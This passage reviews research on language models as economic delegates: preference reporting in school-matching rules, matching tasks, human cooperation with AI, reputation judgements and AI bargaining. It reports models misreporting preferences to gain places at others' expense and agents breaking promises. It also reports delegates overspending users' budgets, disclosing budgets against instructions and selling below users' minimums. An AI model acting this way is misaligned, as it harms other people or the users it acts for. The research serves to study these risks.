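However, models were not honest under every strategy-proof rule. Under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule that lets applicants exchange their priorities, Gemini's honesty rate was usually only 70–90%. GPT-5.2 misreported more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may have misunderstood complicated rules or looked for a strategy where none was needed.

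There is some evidence for the second explanation. In deferred acceptance, the older models in *Engineering Simplicity* put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. The rate rose to 9.1% when the prompt asked what the other students expected the model to do, which is irrelevant under a strategy-proof rule. It fell to 0.2% when the prompt explained that a rejection only redirects an application to the next school, which is why ranking schools honestly is safe.

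Under the Boston mechanism, the models misreported their preferences much more often, and those that did usually got an equal or better place, which sometimes left another applicant worse off. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreporting often left the model itself worse off. The models can therefore exploit a simple weakness when they know everyone's preferences, but they are less reliable when the rule is complicated.

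### When a model has to find the matching

A model could also act as a planner and run the matching itself. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B on this task. Some of their problems require a stable matching, and others are housing markets, where each person starts with a house and may trade it.

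The usual standard for a housing market is the core. An allocation is in the core if no group could trade their original houses among themselves and make every member better off. It is in the strict core if no group could make even one member better off this way without making another member worse off. When people are indifferent between some houses, the strict core may be empty.

For example, suppose persons 1, 2 and 3 own houses 1, 2 and 3. Persons 1 and 3 both want house 2 most and their own house second. Person 2 likes houses 1 and 3 equally, and prefers either to house 2. If persons 1 and 2 swap, persons 2 and 3 can object, because swapping with each other instead would help person 3 and leave person 2 just as happy. If persons 2 and 3 swap, persons 1 and 2 can object in the same way. Every other allocation also fails, so the correct answer is that the strict core is empty.

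The models' accuracy fell quickly as markets grew, even when a solution was guaranteed to exist. GPT-5.2 was good at recognising problems that had no solution when there were ten participants, but no better than the other models when there were 30. It probably relied on something close to trying every possibility. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten houses to ten people, but with 30 of each, the number has 33 digits. Conventional algorithms solve all of these problems efficiently.

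When no solution existed, the models often gave one anyway. Telling them they could answer "no solution" helped in these cases, but they then also gave this answer when solutions existed. When choosing from a list, the models often picked an option that met only a weaker version of the requested standard, and they rarely chose "none of the above" when it was correct.

Pointing out a specific error and letting the model try again helped considerably in housing markets. It hardly helped with stable matchings, because the models had mostly answered that no solution existed, which left no proposal to correct. Letting the models write and run code improved results in smaller markets. With ten participants, their programs tried every possible solution. With 30 or 50, the programs used somewhat more efficient search methods, but often ran out of time with 50.

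Earlier benchmarks found similar limits. All seven models in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) struggled to produce stable matchings on the hardest problems. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) found that even reasoning models had difficulty producing them when a school could admit several students. Newer models may handle larger markets, but ordinary software can run deferred acceptance exactly, so there is little reason to use a language model for this step.

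Language models might be more useful for helping people express their preferences, but they can introduce errors of their own. A person's ranking of 21 individual items does not show whether they would prefer their favourite alone or the other 20 together. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang found that all four models they tested almost always assumed that the bundle with the favourite item was better, usually without stating the assumption. A model that fills such gaps on a user's behalf may misreport the user's preferences without anyone intending it.

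### Unequal delegates under equal rules

A rule can be fair only with respect to the preferences reported to it. A division that is envy-free on paper may leave someone envious if the reports were false, and under the Boston mechanism Ana can lose a place at school Y to Ben, despite her priority there, if he lists Y first. If a city gives priority to children who live near a school, parents whose delegates are good at misreporting preferences can defeat that policy without breaking any rule.

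Strategic voting can help other voters. In the first plurality example, the fifth voter's false ballot elects B, whom three of the five voters prefer to A. If everyone were equally able to vote strategically, the practice would be harder to call unfair. But delegates differ in their ability and willingness to misreport, so two users with the same preferences and formal rights can get different results.

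Users of honest delegates often lose under a manipulable rule such as the Boston mechanism, while delegates that misreport under a strategy-proof rule mainly hurt their own users. For example, a delegate that bids 75 in a second-price auction for an item worth 90 to its user loses whenever the highest rival bid is between those amounts, so the user misses a worthwhile purchase. Since the models that make such mistakes tend to be smaller and older, people who can't afford the best models may lose more often.

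Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets with language models may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than markets with people. The results for the Boston mechanism support this. The evidence from efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance is weaker, because models were more honest than people under that mechanism and often gained nothing by lying. Still, a rule that is safe only because profitable lies are hard to find will become less safe as models get better at finding them.

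For school places and auctions, organisers can choose a strategy-proof rule and explain in the instructions why honesty is safe. Elections with three or more options generally have no such rule, so organisers would have to decide whether delegates may vote strategically. Asking every delegate to vote honestly would work only if all complied, since any that didn't could gain at the expense of the others.

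## How people play against language models

When a user leaves a decision to a model, the people on the other side may react to the model as well as to the decision. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, a tendency psychologists call the machine penalty. For example, drivers refuse to give way to self-driving cars more often than to human drivers, according to evidence cited in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026).

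The penalty could come from beliefs, if people expect a machine to play differently than a person would, or from preferences, if they care less about what it earns. The beauty contest is useful for studying beliefs because generosity hardly matters in it.

### Guessing against two chatbots

Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player guessing contest for £3 against two other students, and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by about 7 points. Three students chose zero against other students, and 11 chose it against the models.

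Six of those 11 explained that the models could reason their way to zero or would already know the game. Four expected the models to cooperate, so that all three players would choose zero and share the prize. This expectation is odd because the players win £3 in total whatever they choose.

Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the change mainly to students with strong strategic reasoning. These students chose zero in at least one two-player contest, found the winning number when they knew everyone else's choices, and played consistently with their own predictions. Only 12 students met all three conditions. They chose zero against the models more often than other students did, but the numbers are small. Four or six of the 11 zeros came from them, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

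GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50, so the students who expected them to choose zero were wrong, but they still won. With guesses of 0, 50 and 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A student who chose zero therefore gets the whole £3, compared with £1 if both models had also chosen zero. But any other number below 50 would have won the £3 too.

Zero beats any two opponents who both choose the same positive number, because the target is then four-ninths of their number, which is closer to zero than to their number. If both opponents choose zero, zero is the only choice that wins anything. Zero is therefore a good choice against two models that answer alike, even if they reason badly, but it can lose when their answers are far apart.

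Some of the fall in guesses may also be due to practice, because every student played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had played several other contests before the one used for the comparison. In those sessions, the average guess fell by only 4.1 points, which was not statistically significant, although the share of zeros still rose from 5.6% to 16.7%.

### When ChatGPT decides for the other player

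Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied five games in which a player's choice also affects what somebody else earns. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. In each interaction, ChatGPT could make decisions for one of the two players. In some groups chance determined whether it did, and in others the player chose. Either way, a real person received whatever ChatGPT earned.

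The games were the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a trust game and a coordination game in which two players try to name the same planet. In the open version of the experiment, the other player made two decisions in each role, one to apply if the person decided and one to apply if ChatGPT did. The table shows the averages.

| Decision | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
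| Sends money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Names the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

People were less trusting, generous and cooperative towards another person when ChatGPT made that person's decision. They also demanded slightly more before accepting an offer made by ChatGPT, which defends a fairness norm but leads to more rejections. All the differences were statistically significant, but most were modest.

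Both beliefs and preferences seem to have made people less cooperative with ChatGPT. In the stag hunt, each player gets 8 if both cooperate, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 1. ChatGPT always cooperated, so a player who defected against it got 3 units less and left the person behind it with 7 less. People who defected more against ChatGPT probably underestimated how often it would cooperate. But a player who decides how much to return in the trust game moves last and has nothing to predict. The lower returns therefore suggest that people also cared less about the other side's payoff. In a questionnaire, participants said that equality mattered less to them when the model decided, although the money still went to a person.

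Asking for both decisions side by side may have exaggerated the difference, since it invites participants to treat the two cases differently.

Participants did not penalise a partner when they did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. Dvorak and colleagues combined participants' decisions into an index of how far they raise payoffs. The index was 0.69 towards people, 0.65 towards ChatGPT and 0.71 towards an unknown partner. Participants expected others to delegate to ChatGPT, and others did so 41% of the time. In the groups that could delegate openly, the index was 0.71 towards people and 0.63 towards delegated decisions. If participants had averaged these two behaviours, weighted by the rate of delegation, the index for an unknown partner would have been about 0.68. They seem to have treated an unknown partner as a person.

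Participants delegated 38% of decisions even when the other player would know about it. The rate ranged from 24% in the stag hunt to 51% for the decision to send money in the trust game. These rates may be a little high, because participants who delegated did not have to write a justification for their choice.

The 647 judges could rarely tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's. They did slightly better than chance in the prisoner's dilemma, at 56%, because only ChatGPT always cooperated. ChatGPT's explanations were more technical than people's, so when the judges also saw written justifications, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game.

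### What people consider appropriate

People may treat a model's decisions differently because they apply different social norms to them. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this with 2,658 participants in the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant rated a series of actions on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and earned a bonus for matching the most common rating in their group. The bonus gave participants a reason to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

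In the British experiment, participants rated the appropriateness of all 11 ways a dictator could split £10 in whole pounds. Some rated splits made by a person, and others rated the same splits made by a model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated an equal split most appropriate. But the model got lower ratings than the person for the eight splits that gave the recipient £7 or less. The ratings run from −1 to 1, and the largest gap was 0.21, about a third of the distance between neighbouring points on the scale.

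Selfish splits were not the only ones affected. An equal split also scored 0.20 lower when a model made it, even though the recipient gets the same £5. To describe the cost of breaking a norm, Niszczota and Antoniou use this formula:

U = payoff − γ × (norm − amount given)²

γ (gamma) measures how much people mind giving less than the norm. An equal split does not fall below the norm, so a larger γ would have no effect, and the norm itself had not changed. Participants therefore seem to object partly to the delegation itself, whatever the model decides.

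In the American experiment, participants rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer in the ultimatum game. Their ratings did not differ significantly between rejections by a person and rejections by a model acting on a person's behalf. People thus seem willing to let models enforce fairness, though they are less happy to have models divide the money.

Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer of 6 or more out of 10 when it came from a model than when it came from a person. They made no such distinction for low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a high offer from a model seems unfair to the model's user.

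Norms do not always match behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected low offers from an AI more often than low offers from a person, but rejected generous offers from an AI less often. That experiment recorded people's actual choices in repeated games, while the ratings were of a single offer made to someone else.

### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

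Wang and colleagues tested whether a model can avoid the machine penalty by behaving differently. They had 1,152 Chinese students play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time. Before each choice, the two players sent each other two messages. Some students played with other students, and the rest played with GPT-4 agents that had one of three personas:

- The selfish agent tried to maximise its own payoff.
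- The cooperative agent tried to maximise the two players' joint payoff.
- The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on its own.

The prompts did not tell the agents to cooperate, defect, or keep or break promises. Each of the four groups had 144 students, and half of the students knew whether their partners were people or machines. They cooperated about as often with fair agents as with people; the difference was 0.11 standard deviations and not statistically significant. They cooperated less with cooperative agents (by 0.52 standard deviations) and selfish agents (by 0.97) than with people.

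The result for cooperative agents is surprising because a partner who always cooperates poses no risk, so people who dislike inequality should cooperate with it most readily. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, cooperation with such a partner depends only on how much a player minds being ahead. Many students apparently did not mind being ahead of a machine that never retaliated. Students who played with cooperative agents also made polarised guesses about what other participants did, while those who played with fair agents expected the most cooperation from others.

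Talking helped the players reach agreements, but they did not always keep them. All three kinds of agent often agreed with students to cooperate, fair agents most often. Cooperative agents always kept their promises, fair agents occasionally broke them and selfish agents often did. Students broke promises to fair agents less often than to the other agents, but more often than to people.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a curve relating students' cooperation to how often agents broke their promises. According to their coefficients, cooperation peaks when an agent breaks about 18% of its promises and is lowest at about 90%. They suggest that people respond well to a partner who is willing to cooperate, but not unconditionally.

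The curve does not show that agents should break some of their promises, because the experiment did not vary the rate of broken promises independently of everything else. The curve combines agents with different personas, which also differed in how they wrote and how often they reached agreements. Students who seemed unreliable may also have caused some of the breaches, since human annotators who read the fair agents' reasoning found that these agents mostly broke promises to avoid risk or an unequal outcome.

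### Why the penalty appears in some experiments

Dvorak and colleagues found a penalty in all five games, while Wang and colleagues found none for fair agents. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first experiment found a gap of only 7 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma, the one game that both used. The second experiment, with 144 students per group, could easily have missed a gap that small. Even so, the clear penalty for cooperative agents suggests that an agent's behaviour matters, and the two experiments differed in several other ways.

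Communication is probably the most important factor. The players in the five games exchanged no messages, and another experiment suggests that messages make a large difference. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, mostly against GPT-5.2. Students cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with a chat before the first round and 85% with a chat before every round. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games, whether or not it could chat, so the difference in that round came from the students.

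With a chat before every round, students cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another student. However, pairs of students had 40 seconds to chat, while students paired with GPT-5.2 had 120 seconds because the model replied more slowly. No pairs of students played without chat. The experiment therefore shows that chatting increases cooperation with a model, but not that it removes a tendency to cooperate less with models than with people.

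Players' reasons to cooperate also differed between the experiments. In the games with GPT-5.2, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Each player got 30 points per round if both cooperated and 17 if both defected, while a lone defector got 37. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, a player who always cooperates can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. One who always defects can expect 37 in the first round and 4 × 17 = 68 in the rest, or 105. Selfish players therefore had a good reason to cooperate once they trusted their partner to do the same. In the other two experiments, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma always earned a player more, because players did not meet the same partner again.

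But conversation alone is not enough, since the selfish and cooperative agents could also talk fluently. The persona matters too, provided people can see its effects. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma, much like a cooperative agent, but participants learned nothing about its choices while they were playing. Letting some of them personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions about their own preferences did not reduce the penalty either. By contrast, Wang and colleagues showed students the result of every round, so they could learn how the agents behaved.

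Like the fair agents, GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, but once a student defected, it punished for longer than people do. Students who could chat every round often cooperated with it unconditionally, whereas with a human partner they mostly copied the partner's previous move. These estimates are uncertain because so few players defected that unconditional and conditional cooperation looked much the same.

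The version of ChatGPT in the five games dates from January 2023. Participants never saw its choices or messages during play, so its ability could hardly have affected them. Their existing beliefs about ChatGPT mattered more, and only about half had used it. People have become more familiar with chatbots since then, but the lower ratings that Niszczota and Antoniou report are from autumn 2025, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain the penalty.

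The most plausible explanation is that people cooperate with a model as they would with a person when they can talk to it and can see that it cooperates but won't let itself be exploited. To confirm this, researchers would have to vary conversation, feedback and persona in a single experiment. The fair persona is also untested in the ultimatum and trust games, where conversation might help less.

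### Whether disclosure helps

If people treat machines worse, hiding that a partner is a machine could make everyone better off. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues described this conflict between transparency and efficiency before language models were common, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. The hidden delegation in the five games is further evidence for it. *When Trust Collides* (2025) also supports it, reporting that people cooperated more with AI agents presented as human than with those presented as language models.

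The disadvantage of being labelled as AI is clearest in an experiment in which every player was human. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled some players as AI, and players did not know their own label.

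In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by those labelled as human. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent with each label initially offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. AI-labelled players were also slightly less likely to be part of the final deal (83.5% compared with 88.2%), but most of the earnings gap came from their getting less when they were included. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

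The gap was similar whether the AI was described as a person's delegate (£0.15 per round) or as independent (£0.16). Someone who uses an openly labelled delegate could therefore end up with less money, even if the delegate bargains as well as a person would.

Labelling a player as AI does not always change how people play, though. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) had 236 people play a public goods game in groups of three people and one simple program. Labelling the program as AI rather than human changed contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the program had contributed or single it out for worse treatment.

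The best argument for telling people which partners are bots is that it lets them learn how bots treat them. In three experiments with 975 people, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, had participants choose between human partners and bots run by a language model. The bots were more generous than the humans, but when their identity was hidden, participants did not prefer them and often credited humans with the bots' good behaviour. When the bots were identified, participants chose them less often at first, but over time they learned which kind of partner treated them better and came to choose bots more often than humans.

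This finding is compatible with the lasting gap in the bargaining experiment, because the "AI" players there were people. They were not systematically more generous than anyone else, so participants had no greater generosity to discover. A label is likely to help a machine only if the machine is a better partner and people deal with it often enough to notice.

People also need to know that a model is deciding when it is a worse partner. In the trust game, ChatGPT often sent money but returned little. Senders who did not know that it was deciding could not protect themselves, and their high trust was partly a mistake that cost them money.

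Dvorak and colleagues warn that transparency rules such as those in the EU's AI Act could have unintended harmful effects, but they recommend combining disclosure with measures that build trust, such as rigorous independent testing. People cooperated at high rates with both the fair agents and GPT-5.2 while knowing that they were machines, which is another reason to disclose. In a one-off decision without conversation, disclosure probably still leaves the model's user somewhat worse off.

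### When models judge other people's cooperation

People also ask models whether someone else behaved well. Such judgements can affect cooperation, because people often help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2026) studied how 21 models judge decisions to help or refuse someone, and what would happen if everyone adopted a model's standards.

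Each of the 43,200 prompts described someone who either helped or refused to help a person with a good or bad reputation. The model had to call the potential helper good or bad. When the person had a good reputation, almost every model called those who helped good and those who refused bad. The models' answers differed when the person had a bad reputation.

Pires and colleagues then used a mathematical model of 100 people who each always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation. Helping gives the recipient five times what the helper gives up, and people tend to copy whoever is doing better. The table shows how often people would help each other under each standard norm if everyone followed it and agreed on everyone's reputation.

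| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Rate of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Stern judging works best in this setting because people keep their good reputation if they refuse to help a bad person and lose it if they help one. With image scoring, anyone who refuses to help a bad person gets a bad reputation. With shunning, anyone who meets a bad person gets a bad reputation whatever they do, so bad reputations spread.

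Most of the language models fell between image scoring and simple standing, which would give a rate of about 50% to 75%. In most families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

The ranking changes when people form their own opinions and don't share them. Suppose Dana considers Eli bad and refuses to help him, while Farah considers him good. Under stern judging, Farah now considers Dana bad, so one disagreement leads to another. Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced the most cooperation when everyone agreed on reputations but almost none when opinions were private. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so it avoids this problem and keeps cooperation at a moderate level. A norm that works well on a platform with public ratings may therefore work badly where people rely on private impressions.

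Instructions can change a model's norm, but not always for the better. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring. That makes sense if opinions are private, but if reputations are public, a complete move from simple standing to image scoring would reduce the rate of helping from 75% to 51%. Asking the models to imagine themselves in the helper's position made Phi-4 more lenient but Llama 3.1 8B stricter.

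These rates show how the norms compare under simplified conditions and are not forecasts. The calculation assumes that everyone consults the same model and accepts its judgement, whereas real people would use different models and sometimes disagree with them. Researchers have not yet tested whether people follow a model's advice about whom to consider good or bad. The models' judgements also varied with the situation and with the names in the prompt, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

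## Bargaining by language models on people's behalf

In laboratory games, people delegated roughly two in five decisions to ChatGPT. A model that buys or sells for a user has a harder task than ChatGPT had in those games. It has to put the user's interests first, may know the highest price the user would pay, and may face another model acting for someone else.

Suppose a seller won't accept less than 60 for a used desk and a buyer won't pay more than 100. At a price of p, the seller gains p − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − p. The total gain is 40 at any price from 60 to 100, and the price determines only how they split it. For example, each gains 20 at a price of 80, while the seller gains 35 and the buyer 5 at a price of 95. If the language models bargaining for them fail to agree, neither gains anything.

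The buyer's delegate needs to know that the item is worth 100 to the buyer, or it can't tell when to walk away. But if the seller's delegate finds this out, it can ask for 99 and refuse to lower the price. The sale then becomes an ultimatum game, in which a selfish buyer should accept a gain of 1. Users therefore have to trust their delegates with information that the other side could use against them.

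### Fifteen thousand simulated sales

In December 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations between five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The announcement did not name the models, but it evidently refers to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, April 2026), which tested models from 2025.

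Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, using the same 600 product listings. In 400 of these, the buyer's maximum price was above the seller's minimum, so both could gain from a deal. Neither side had access to the other's limit. The seller posted a price, and the two then took turns for up to ten rounds. The prompts included instructions to maximise one's own gain and suggested tactics such as an ambitious opening offer.

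The table shows the average share of the total gain that each model captured. The last two columns count failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Buyer, deals only | Seller, deals only | Buyer, overall | Seller, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 33.1% | 45.7% |
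| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers generally did better than buyers, probably because they named the first price. The choice of model mattered about as much. When Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, it kept 11.6% of the gain, which would mean a price of about 95 for the desk. When o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, it kept 61.8%, which would mean a price of about 75.

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then made larger concessions than any other seller, lowering its price each round by 55% of the remaining gap to its minimum. For the desk, it would ask for 182, then 115, then 85. A seller that opened at 120 and conceded at the same rate would next ask for 87, then 72. The high opening gave o3 room to discover how much each buyer would pay, and the concessions kept buyers from leaving.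 As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than the other models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash ended its negotiations soonest as a buyer. It also conceded fastest, but still reached the fewest deals of any buyer (86.4%, compared with 98.0% for o3). It did worst when its limit was low, keeping 17% of the gain when its limit was in the lowest fifth of buyers' limits and 30% when it was in the highest.

Bergemann and colleagues observed these tactics but didn't assign them at random, so something else about o3 may explain part of its success. Results from a competition at MIT suggest a different approach. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had participants write and refine prompts for agents that then took part in more than 120,000 negotiations. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warm agents tended to do better. Aggressive agents sometimes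 got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they reached an impasse more often.

The two findings are compatible. A seller can open with a high price in a friendly tone, and o3 conceded quickly after its opening offer. The competition also used scenarios with varied objectives. When a negotiation covers several issues, a friendly exchange can reveal trades that benefit both sides, but no such trades exist in a sale where the only issue is price.

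Strong delegates also got weak ones to break their users' price limits. In 200 listings, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so there should have been no sale. But GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these cases when o3 was the buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. A weak delegate can therefore leave its user worse off than if it had never negotiated.

Small models can be trained to bargain better, but the training has side effects. Fine-tuning Qwen3 models on negotiations by a stronger model roughly doubled their share of the gain but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the number of deals but reversed some of the increase in their share, because the rewards didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

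### When delegates know each other's limits

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegates waste less time and miss fewer deals when each knows the other's limit. The study used ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and in most of the experiments copies of the same model dealt with one another. The researchers kept the markets and instructions the same and changed only what the prompt disclosed about the other side: no information, coarse information such as a ranking, or everyone's exact values and costs.

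In one of the markets, a double auction, three buyers each submitted a bid and three sellers each submitted an asking price, all at the same time and with no revisions. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was below the ask.

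The table shows the share of the maximum possible gain that five of the models achieved. With coarse information, delegates knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost.

| Model | Coarse information | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

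The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the matched pairs could have produced more than 99% of the possible gain. The losses came from the prices, because with full disclosure sellers asked for more with all ten models and buyers bid less with nine.

The desk example shows how this happens. Suppose that with coarse information the seller cautiously asks for 70 and the buyer bids 90, so they trade at 80. With full disclosure, the seller's delegate asks for 95 because the buyer would still gain at that price, and the buyer's delegate bids 65 because the seller would still gain. The bid is below the ask, so they don't trade and lose the whole gain of 40.

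Better reasoning about equilibrium doesn't solve this problem, because every price from 65 to 95 is an equilibrium. If the seller asks for 95 and the buyer bids 95, for example, neither can gain by changing alone. With full disclosure, each side knows the other's limit but still doesn't know which of these prices the other expects. Like the couple in the Battle of the Sexes, the delegates both get nothing when each aims for its own favourite outcome.

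The pattern of losses fits this explanation. Full disclosure reduced the number of trades for nine models when even the least profitable trade had a wide margin. It increased trades for several models when that margin was narrow, probably because the delegates had less to argue over and knowing the exact values helped them find a price inside a small gap.

When delegates could talk, the damage was mostly to how the gain was divided. In two-message bargaining over a single item, one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 69% of the gain in completed deals when they knew only that a worthwhile price existed, and 97% with full disclosure. For the desk, that raises the price from about 88 to 99. The share taken by sellers who could only respond fell from 27% to 0.4%. Longer conversations made the division more equal for most models, but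 Grok 4.7 sellers who moved first still took 98.7% in conversations of up to six messages.

Full disclosure can also produce more deals and worse ones. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate rose from 70% to 93%. The balance of those agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24 on this scale:

balance = 4 × buyer's gain × seller's gain / (total gain)²

An equal split scores 1. In the desk example, a score of 0.84 corresponds to a 12–28 split of the gain and 0.24 to roughly 3–37. Each rate comes from only 30 negotiations, so small differences between models mean little.

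More information helped when the best trade was hard to find. In exchanges of two kinds of goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gain from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models did better with exact values than with rankings, and GPT-6 Sol's result hardly changed.

### Unequal delegates with real goods

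Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining on behalf of real users, who, unlike simulated ones, can notice that they got a bad deal. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received $100 to spend. Their AI delegates then bargained in an office marketplace without consulting them. In the market where employees exchanged the actual goods, the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

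The researchers also ran three parallel markets with the same people and items. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Users completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

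Participants rated deals made by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, without knowing which model had acted for them. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the survey can't establish whether they noticed a small difference. An ordinary user has even less chance of noticing, because they see only one result, while participants could compare results from all four markets.

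Telling a delegate to bargain aggressively didn't make up for a weaker model. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers paid no less.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with books. After a five-minute chat, a delegate's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because delegates had too little information about their users. Poor information had also led a delegate in the earlier experiment to buy its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. When the researchers reran the book market with other models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

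Both experiments involved a company's own staff and its own models, in a friendly setting. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when older models simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and houses. When DeepSeek-R1 sold to a weaker model, the buyer paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 would have. When it bought from a weaker model, the price was 7–14% lower. These are percentages of the sale price, and because the cost of the goods stayed the same, the seller's profit fell by a larger percentage.

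Having a delegate may still be better than bargaining alone. *PieArena* (2026) compared language models with people in 167 negotiation sessions at a business school and found that the leading models performed at the level of MBA students. A user who negotiates worse than those students could gain from a delegate even if someone else's delegate is better.

### Broken limits and dishonest instructions

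Some delegates spend more than the buyer wanted. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B had an overspending rate of 11.8%, compared with 2.7% for o3. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose delegate agreed to pay $900.

Many buyer delegates also revealed their budget when the seller asked, although their prompts told them not to unless necessary. Some sellers then quoted a price close to the budget, even above the retail price, and the buyers accepted. A high budget led delegates to pay more even when they kept it private, because they bargained less once the price was within it. The average discount differed by nearly nine percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts.

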